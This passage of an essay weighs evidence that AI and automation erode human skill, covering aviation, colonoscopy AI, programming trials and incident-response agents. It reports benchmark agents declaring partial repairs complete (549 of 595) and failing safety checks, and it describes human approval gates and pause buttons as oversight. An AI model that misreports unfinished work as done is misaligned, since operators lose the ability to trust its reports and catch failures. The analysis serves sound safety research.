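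These correlations show the direction of an effect but little about its size. If every extra step of automation made people just one second slower to recover, the correlation could still be −1. Most participants were students, and they took over from the automation in the same experiment in which they had used it. The results therefore reflect people losing track of a situation, and perhaps not having learned the task very well, rather than skills fading over years.

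Researchers disagree about whether the same trade-off exists in complex work. Kaber worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that the trade-off model could still be useful to designers if researchers simplified some parts of it and elaborated others. Jamieson and Skraaning make a more basic objection, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so nobody can predict how operators will perform in them from experiments on simpler tasks. They would rather study complex work directly and draw general principles from that.

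Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in realistic nuclear control-room work and didn't find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't been a proper test.

Both sides can be partly right. The control-room result is a good reason not to treat the trade-off as universal. Control rooms have trained crews, written procedures and many sources of information, so automating one function more heavily might make little difference to how a failure turns out. But a study that finds no effect may have had too few crews to detect one, and it can only test the trade-off if the failure forces the crew to do what the automation had been doing. The 18 experiments are better at isolating the effect of automation, but we can learn less from them about experienced people working in teams.

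An on-call team is somewhere in between. Its engineers are experts in a complex system, but the engineer who gets woken up may be alone for the first half hour, with no crew to notice what they miss. I expect some trade-off, but these studies don't provide a good way to estimate its size.

The results suggest that letting an agent choose and ship fixes is riskier during a breakdown than letting it diagnose the problem. Letting it diagnose may do more harm to operators' long-term skill, though, because diagnosing is better practice for them than shipping fixes.

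### Why flying became safer anyway

Aviation automated heavily and became much safer, which is the obvious objection. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal airline accidents in 1985, and 420 deaths in 11 in 2025. *Conversation Aviation* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), also describes serious accidents as rare, even though traffic has passed its pre-pandemic level. If pilots' skills have been eroding for decades, the damage is hard to see in these numbers.

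Comparing 2025 with 1985 exaggerates the improvement, because 1985 was the worst year on record for deaths. But the long-term trend is real, as accidents per million flights fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019, according to the International Air Transport Association.

Accident statistics also give little sign that automation itself is a major cause. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) examined 16 years of accidents in a US government database and found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the total, but automation problems did not. The analysis could have missed a modest contribution over that period, though, and investigators may well record a pilot's fading skill as pilot error.

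It's hard to know how much automation contributed to safer flying, because engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control improved over the same period. But it very probably helped, since it reduces errors due to fatigue and flies more precisely than people do. The objection refutes any argument that skill loss must make a system less safe overall.

A fall in accidents doesn't show that pilots kept their skills. Suppose that in every million flights, pilots have to rescue 1,000 from serious trouble and fail 1% of the time, which results in ten accidents. Automation then cuts the number of flights that need rescuing to 100, but pilots are out of practice and fail 3% of the time. Accidents fall from ten to three, although pilots are three times as likely to fail when needed. Flying would be safer overall as long as the failure rate stayed below 10%.

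This works only because automation removed most of the situations that needed a rescue. In the hypothetical on-call team, the agent closes 108 routine incidents a year but leaves all three surprises to the engineers. Suppose the engineers used to mishandle 1% of routine incidents, and the agent mishandles only 0.2% of those it closes. Suppose also that the engineers now mishandle 30% of surprises, up from 10%, because they're out of practice.

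| Mishandled incidents a year | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Surprises | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The total number of mishandled incidents falls. But if a mishandled surprise does five times as much harm as a mishandled routine incident, the yearly harm nearly doubles, from the equivalent of 2.7 mishandled routine incidents to 4.8. A manager who only counts mishandled incidents would miss this increase. Whether the agent makes the service safer depends on how many surprises it prevents or resolves, and on how bad the remaining ones are.

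Aviation also automated with checks on skill that most software companies don't have. The pilots in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator events a year, and their flying could be judged against a licensing standard, which seven of the captains failed. On-call engineers have no licence to renew, so a company might discover a similar loss of skill only during an outage.

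## What do studies of people working with AI show?

The pilots and accountants in older studies used software that follows fixed rules. To find out whether AI has similar effects, researchers let people work with it, then take it away and measure their performance. Much of this research comes from colonoscopy clinics, and most of the rest comes from short experiments with programmers, students and online volunteers.

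### Do doctors spot less after using AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. The AI is an assistant rather than an agent, because the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

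In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI was then on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some procedures without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%). The doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

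If AI caused this, it's a large loss in a short time, equivalent to missing about a fifth of the patients in whom the doctors would previously have found an adenoma. But doctors using the AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before they had it, even though a meta-analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become less watchful even with the AI's help, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

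A change in the patients may have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks this heavier workload might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking while they drew the camera back out. Without them, we can't tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or were just more rushed.

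A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided adenoma detection after their centre introduced AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched similar patients and compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without. Doctors who had high detection rates before the AI was introduced still had high rates in unaided procedures, and those with lower rates showed no significant change.

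Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, don't dispute this but object that doctors at the same centre found more invasive cancers without the AI than with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team responds that the difference is based on only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, and the team doubts that AI makes much difference to finding growths that large. They think it's more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching missed. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it makes the centre's unaided detection rates harder to interpret.

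*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the three studies and reports a prospective trial in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of five millimetres or more.

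| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in these doctors' results between the first and last phases, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any point.

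### Why the colonoscopy studies disagree

The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the time the researchers tested them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after the AI is gone. Doctors who use AI every other day might get into the habit of waiting for a mark to appear on the screen. In an experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved over less of the picture when the AI was on.

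This would be a lapse of attention rather than skill decay. The Polish doctors had kept practising, with 648 unaided procedures in the second period compared with 795 in the first. But a lapse of attention could still matter a great deal to operators. Like the Polish doctors, an engineer whose agent fails during an outage has to work without the AI they were relying on the day before.

The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study's measure excludes polyps smaller than five millimetres, but many of the extra growths found with AI are small. If AI mainly makes doctors less alert to small growths, the effect would show up in the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per procedure was almost the same before and after AI was introduced, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

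van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a kinder explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The letter treats this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data can't test this, because they don't show what the doctors were attending to.

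The mix of patients can also change detection rates a lot. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone can't explain the fall of six percentage points in the overall rate. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The reason for the examination may matter more. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who came for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. In Poland, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

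In the other two studies, improvement through ordinary experience may have hidden a loss. The doctors in Japan had three years to improve this way. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and would probably have improved in that time with or without AI. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

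The Polish and Norwegian results may not conflict. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of 0.8 would fit both intervals. At that ratio, a doctor who used to find a polyp or adenoma in 28% of procedures would find one in about 24%.

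*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and other medical evidence and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The Polish team calls its own study hypothesis-generating. A modest, temporary loss of skill seems plausible to me, but these studies are weak evidence that AI has made experienced doctors worse at their jobs.

### Learning a new tool with AI

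The colonoscopy doctors were already skilled before they started using AI, but an engineer who joins a team after the agent is in place still has to learn the job. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have run randomised trials.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and the assistant could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

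The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the part of the quiz closest to what an on-call engineer does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. However, they hadn't planned this comparison, so it's weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had AI by how they used it.

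| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
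| Repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts were also quick. This suggests that AI doesn't have to reduce learning if people use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable.

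The four people who relied on AI to find their errors had the worst scores and took the longest. This matters for on-call teams because companies now have agents find errors. But these four may have kept asking for help because they were already struggling.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much participants remembered a month later. The assistant also only answered questions in a chat window. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the trial, predicts that agents will affect skills more than the chat assistant did, since they do more of the work. Anthropic makes such agents, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, but the trial didn't test this prediction.

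### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Students who worked with the agent built a more accurate game and finished sooner. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The agent had shown them every change for approval and summarised what it did, but this didn't give them the understanding that the other students got from writing the code. Agent users who copied and pasted their requests or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

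Students who had done better on a web programming test beforehand understood their code better, whether or not they had used the agent. But with the agent, weaker students built games as accurate as those of stronger ones, so a manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told who understood the code.

Next, the students got an unannounced task, which was to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and build a reset button with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better on this task too, apparently because they started with better code. But when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

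That adjustment may make the agent's effect look worse than it is. A student who built a good game without an agent was probably a strong programmer, while a student who built one with an agent might be average. The study also adjusted for the background test, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture everything about a programmer's ability. The unadjusted result is easier to trust. It shows that students who used an agent understood their code less but could still extend it.

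An agent may leave an on-call team's service in better condition, so that the engineers can make simple changes more easily even though they know less about how it works. But if the service fails in an unexpected way, the engineers have to work out why, and the students had no comparable task.

### Giving up sooner

People also need to keep trying when the answer doesn't come quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In each, some people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which they could skip without penalty.

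| Final problems | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment was flawed because participants had to solve at least three of the earlier problems to stay in the analysis, and those with AI could do that by copying its answers, so more of the weaker ones stayed in. In the second experiment, everyone took a short screening test before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The effect on performance therefore seems real but fairly small for fractions, and the evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent.

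In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, but participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups may have differed for other reasons. Thirty-seven participants had access to the AI but said they didn't use it. They solved 89%, 12 points more than the people who never had it, although both groups worked unaided. That difference must come mostly from what sort of people they were, or from chance, and so could some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

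Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, so they can't say whether the effect lasts or builds up. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist, and much less than an engineer with angry customers waiting.

Researchers can't always be sure that people are working unaided. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, and any who did so anyway would have distorted the results.

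### People who kept what they gained

The best evidence against the erosion argument is a workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined customer-service staff whose software suggested replies to customers. The suggestions raised the number of problems staff resolved by 15% on average, and less experienced staff benefited most. When outages cut off the suggestions, staff who had been using them kept their gains, apparently because they had learned from the AI how to do the job better.

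This contradicts the claim that people always get worse at work AI helps them with. In some ways it's more convincing than the laboratory trials, because the staff were doing their normal jobs and had used the assistant for much longer than an hour.

Some experiments also found lasting benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gains went mostly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked the AI to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and they improved by nearly a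 full standard deviation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, but the study included only six doctors.

Fan also describes results in the other direction. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on math practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. The trial is stronger evidence than the comparisons between users of the same tool because the researchers decided which students got hints. It doesn't show exactly why the hints helped, since students could still choose how much thinking to do.

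The successes seem to have in common that people kept doing the task. Dozens of times a day, customer-service staff saw a suggestion, decided whether to use it, and found out how the customer reacted, which gave them both an example of good work and feedback on it. Engineers might learn in the same way by finishing investigations that an agent started, but not from incidents that the agent closes on its own.

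The outages also tested mostly routine work. Losing the assistant was unexpected, but customers presumably had much the same problems as the day before, so staff who had learned better answers to common questions could keep using them. The result shows that AI can teach people to do routine work well, but not how they would cope with a problem that neither they nor the AI had seen.

### How many studies tested surprises?

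The studies differ on points that matter for the erosion argument: whether people already had the skill, whether they did familiar work after the AI was removed, and whether the AI was an assistant or an agent.

| Study | Skill at risk | Work after the AI was gone | Type of AI | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Existing | Familiar | Assistant | Worse |
| Okumura and colleagues | Existing | Familiar | Assistant | No decline |
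| Pedersen and colleagues | Existing for six doctors, still developing for seven | Familiar | Assistant | No significant change |
| Shen and Tamkin | New | Quiz on the same material | Assistant | Worse |
| Balepur and colleagues | New knowledge of their own code | Quiz, then an unannounced extension | Agent | Worse on the quiz, slightly better on the extension |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly existing | More problems of the same kind | Assistant | Worse |
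| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Both | Familiar | Assistant | Better than before AI |

None of these seven studies tested a surprise. Balepur and colleagues came closest by giving students an unannounced task, but the instructions told the students exactly what to build. The airline pilots who had to fly a simulator with a blocked airspeed sensor faced something much more like a surprise than anyone in the AI studies.

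The evidence on skill decay is also limited. The doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing unaided procedures throughout, and the online participants used AI for at most 15 minutes. Only the Norwegian trial had a phase in which doctors used AI for every procedure in the study, and they still looked at the screen themselves. None of these studies covers an engineer who has barely diagnosed a fault in a year because an agent did it.

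The evidence on never-skilling is better. Two randomised experiments found that programmers understood less when AI did the work for them, and the school trial found the same for mathematics. But the customer-service study shows that newcomers can learn from AI, so the risk of never-skilling depends heavily on how much of the work they still do themselves.

Only one study in the table used an agent, and its participants were students who worked with the agent for less than an hour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far less capable than current models, and it waited for instructions, unlike an on-call agent.

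## Will people still have to handle the surprises?

None of the studies that took AI away from people tested them on a surprise. But even a large loss of skill would matter only if people still have to deal with surprises. If agents come to handle surprises better than engineers do, a company could stop training engineers to handle them, much as programmers stopped learning to write machine-level code.

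### The case that people become dispensable

Agents already resolve most incidents of the kinds they're allowed to handle. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a group of agents that fixes over 90% of well-understood failures in a large cloud network without a person, in minutes rather than hours. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) reports that agents on a cloud network resolved 96.6% of the incidents that qualified for automatic handling. The number of qualifying categories grew from 12 to 47 in six months, and the agents caused no incidents in the two most severe classes. If this continues, fewer and fewer events will be surprises to the agents.

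The sceptics' objection that AI can only repeat what it has seen before, which Reed, following Endsley, made about novel incidents, no longer holds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No model could have copied that progress from an earlier example.

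Agents may also gain the practice that engineers lose. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that turns each incident it resolves into a reusable procedure. Across 11 applications, it fixed recurring faults up to 2.1 times faster than an agent with no memory. A company can copy these procedures to every team, whereas it loses an engineer's experience when the engineer resigns.

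People have given up skills like this before. Reed points out that hardly anyone writes assembly language now, because compilers translate ordinary code into machine instructions. Programmers coped when the generation that knew assembly retired, although Bainbridge's reasoning implies they should have been in trouble. A few specialists kept the skill, and nobody asks the rest to practise it in case the compiler fails.

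Agents wouldn't have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that engineers who stay in practice mishandle 10% of surprises and engineers who are out of practice mishandle 30%. If the agent resolves two thirds of surprises and passes on the rest, the out-of-practice engineers mishandle 30% of the remaining third, which is 10% of the total. If the agent resolves more than two thirds, the company mishandles fewer surprises than before, even though its engineers are three times as likely to mishandle the ones they get. This assumes that the agent can identify which surprises it can't handle, does no damage before it passes them on, and doesn't leave only the hardest ones.

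### How well agents repair live systems

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 repair tasks in *Incident-Arena*. For each task, they planted one or more faults in a working business application and gave the agent an hour to fix it under simulated customer traffic. A repair passed only if the service recovered, the fix lasted, and the agent stayed within its permissions. Across 3,000 trials, the best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time.

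The agents took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes, but they were worse at recognizing when they had finished. In 1,638 trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of these trials still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, for example by raising a limit it had already set correctly.

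Agents also reported success when they had done only part of the job. On tasks with several faults, they made only some of the necessary changes in 595 trials, and declared 549 of these repairs complete. This undermines the assumption that an agent hands problems it can't handle to people. In the example above, if the agent wrongly reported 5% of surprises as fixed, it would have to resolve about 78% of surprises, rather than 67%, to make up for the engineers' lost skill.

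*DiagDBench* (2026) found much the same with databases, where agents usually dealt with the main cause but didn't properly check that the whole workload had recovered. Agents did worse under load in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests them on a continuous stream of overlapping faults. The best score was 41.3 out of 100. As the load rose, agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time, so agents can become saturated too.

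Fu and colleagues didn't test engineers on their tasks, so we don't know whether people would do better. They cite another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That gap may not last. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of the *Incident-Arena* trials and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%, and newer models than any in that test are already available.

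However, giving the same models more time to reason hardly helped. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to operations, because a computer can check every step of a proof, whereas an agent that repairs a live service has to work out for itself whether the repair worked.

### Who handles which incidents now

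Most published accounts describe agents handling familiar incidents and people handling unusual ones. Some of these accounts are opinion, such as InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which reports a discussion among practitioners who expect people to be left with the rare, ambiguous failures that AI can't solve. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), engineers describe adding agents to a support team, where the agents gather information and follow procedures that people wrote.

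| Account | What agents handle | What people handle | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Minor incidents | Approval of critical actions, and cases the agent can't explain | Google's description of its own system |
| Malik | Over 90% of well-understood failures | Novel failures and those that cross several technical domains | Operator's own measurements |
| *From Reactive to Autonomous* | 96.6% of incidents that qualify | Incidents that don't qualify | Operator's own measurements |
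| *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* | Information gathering and written procedures | Decisions | Engineers' account of a live deployment |
| InfoQ | Routine failures | Rare and ambiguous failures | Practitioners' opinion |

The two measured percentages cover only the incidents that the companies judged suitable for agents. For example, if half of all incidents qualified, an agent that resolved 96.6% of those would resolve about 48% of the total. The figures also don't show whether engineers would have done better or worse on the same incidents.

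Independent evidence is scarce. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only assisted a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of the last two had been tested in a controlled comparison in live operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in controlled tests at Google, an AI that suggests likely causes to engineers cut the time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Because that AI only helps engineers, the result doesn't show whether AI could replace them.

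Google's design relies on people most when conditions are unusual. If an agent asks to act alone while the live system is in an abnormal state, the software that carries out its actions sends the request to an engineer for approval. Malik's system likewise calls in people when an incident looks very different from known patterns. Both companies evidently don't yet trust agents to handle surprises, though they could rely on people less as the agents improve.

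AI could also cause more surprises. The practitioners in InfoQ's report point out that the number of incidents depends on how many changes engineers make to the software and how likely each is to break something. Google's engineers write that organisations are aiming for up to four times as much output from AI coding tools. If the number of changes quadrupled and each became half as likely to cause an incident, there would be twice as many incidents. Even if agents resolved a growing share of surprises, the number that reach people might not fall.

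### When trouble accumulates

In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) let problems build up, whereas most tests give an agent one problem at a time. They ran both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each of 12 simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients or monitoring people overnight in a sleep clinic, for a total of 120 runs. Each run had a light, a medium and a heavy stage. Every stage added a technical fault, a difficulty with the patient, and an operational problem such as a staff shortage or a queue, while earlier problems remained unsolved.

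At the light stage, 10 of the 120 action plans involved help from people, compared with 111 at the medium stage and all 120 at the heavy stage. The core task required a person's action or decision in none of the plans at the light stage, 54 at the medium stage and 88 at the heavy stage.

The requests for help were often vague. The number of plans that brought in at least two professional roles rose from none at the light stage to 86 at the heavy stage. But only 62 of the heavy-stage plans included a specific request to an identifiable role or team. In the others, staff would have had to work out who was supposed to do what, possibly while short-handed.

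The agents sometimes improvised sensibly. A registration agent, whose job was to take down patients' details, told someone with a bleeding hand to keep pressure on the bandage and hold the hand up.

This study is weaker evidence that agents need people than its numbers make it seem. Bai and colleagues designed each stage to leave the agent with less control and fewer ways to recover, so the agents' requests for help are unsurprising. An agent that can't touch a patient also has to call a nurse eventually, however intelligent it is. The models only wrote plans, without using tools or seeing what happened next. The results may be better evidence of when people would be needed than of how often. The agents handled minor problems themselves and turned to people when several things had gone wrong, which is when operators have the least time to catch up.

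### Whether people can catch the agent's mistakes

Even skilled people may be a poor safeguard if they see the AI's answer first. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe testing 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They did this without AI, with an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

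Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who went on to have an emergency than about those who didn't. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A drop of 100% would mean that participants no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger drop would mean that they were more worried about the patients who didn't have an emergency.

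Nurses working alone found some of the cases that misled the algorithm easy, so they had the skill to get them right, but they stopped using it properly once they saw a wrong prediction. Even notes that contradicted the prediction didn't protect them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Notes without a prediction had similar but smaller effects in both directions.

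These results show that AI which is usually right can still do serious harm when it's wrong, and that keeping a skilled person involved may not prevent this. Most participants were students. Experienced nurses might resist a bad prediction better, but Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes. If companies want people as a backup, those people probably need to reach their own view before they see the agent's.

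### Best performance and consistent performance

An agent that can solve a problem won't necessarily solve it every time. Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant.

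The five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required them to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

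This matters for incidents because a repair can take many steps. An agent that got each step right 98% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete a 20-step repair only about two thirds of the time. Real agents check their work and retry, so the actual figure could be much higher.

We can't estimate an on-call agent's failure rate from these results, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Also, about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, whereas incident work is mostly text. People weren't very consistent either. Four people answered the original question in each group, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. The study shows that a model's best performance overstates its reliability, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable.

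The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures, because a second attempt can catch occasional errors but not consistent ones. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

### What would still need a person

One reason people will still be needed is that the agent itself can go down. If one of Malik's agents stops responding, the incident goes to an engineer, and if failures rise across all categories, the whole system can switch to giving advice only. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent during a catastrophic outage. Both precautions are sensible, but engineers would get the routine incidents back just as they were dealing with a surprise. A running agent can also refuse to help. In *Incident-Arena*, safeguards against hacking sometimes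 blocked legitimate repairs, though retrying usually solved this. A more intelligent model doesn't prevent a power cut or a cloud outage, so the need for people during outages shrinks only if companies also pay for a separate backup.

Faults that all copies of a model share are harder to guard against. Malik's system requires several separate runs of a model to agree before it makes a critical decision. That helps with occasional errors, but runs that share a fault will agree on the wrong answer. Using models from different companies may not be enough. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 on the other three variants combined.

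People tend to make different mistakes from models. Across 19 types of question, the ones that were hardest for people were often the easiest for models (a correlation of −0.64). People were good at counting objects but did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This difference is a better reason to keep human skill than any claim that people are more accurate. As models improve, they will share fewer blind spots, but any that remain could still affect thousands of services at once.

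Coordination is the need most likely to shrink. Reed argues that people work well together in an incident because they can interrupt each other, redirect each other's attention and predict what a colleague will do, and that they can't do any of this with ordinary automation. Agents already accept interruptions in plain language, and they may become more predictable. Malik says they still need development to handle incidents that cross from networks into other systems. But when an outage involves several companies, their interests can conflict, and someone must have the authority to commit each company to a plan.

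That authority is part of the last need for people, which is to make decisions that a person must answer for. According to the support-team study, people "will inevitably be held accountable to the results". More capable AI doesn't change this, because accountability depends on law and on what customers and the public accept. People can be accountable for work without having all the skills to do it. A hospital director, for example, answers for surgery that she couldn't perform. But she does need to understand the options well enough to choose between them, and the nurses' results suggest that this is difficult when an AI has already recommended one.

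### When it is reasonable to let a skill go

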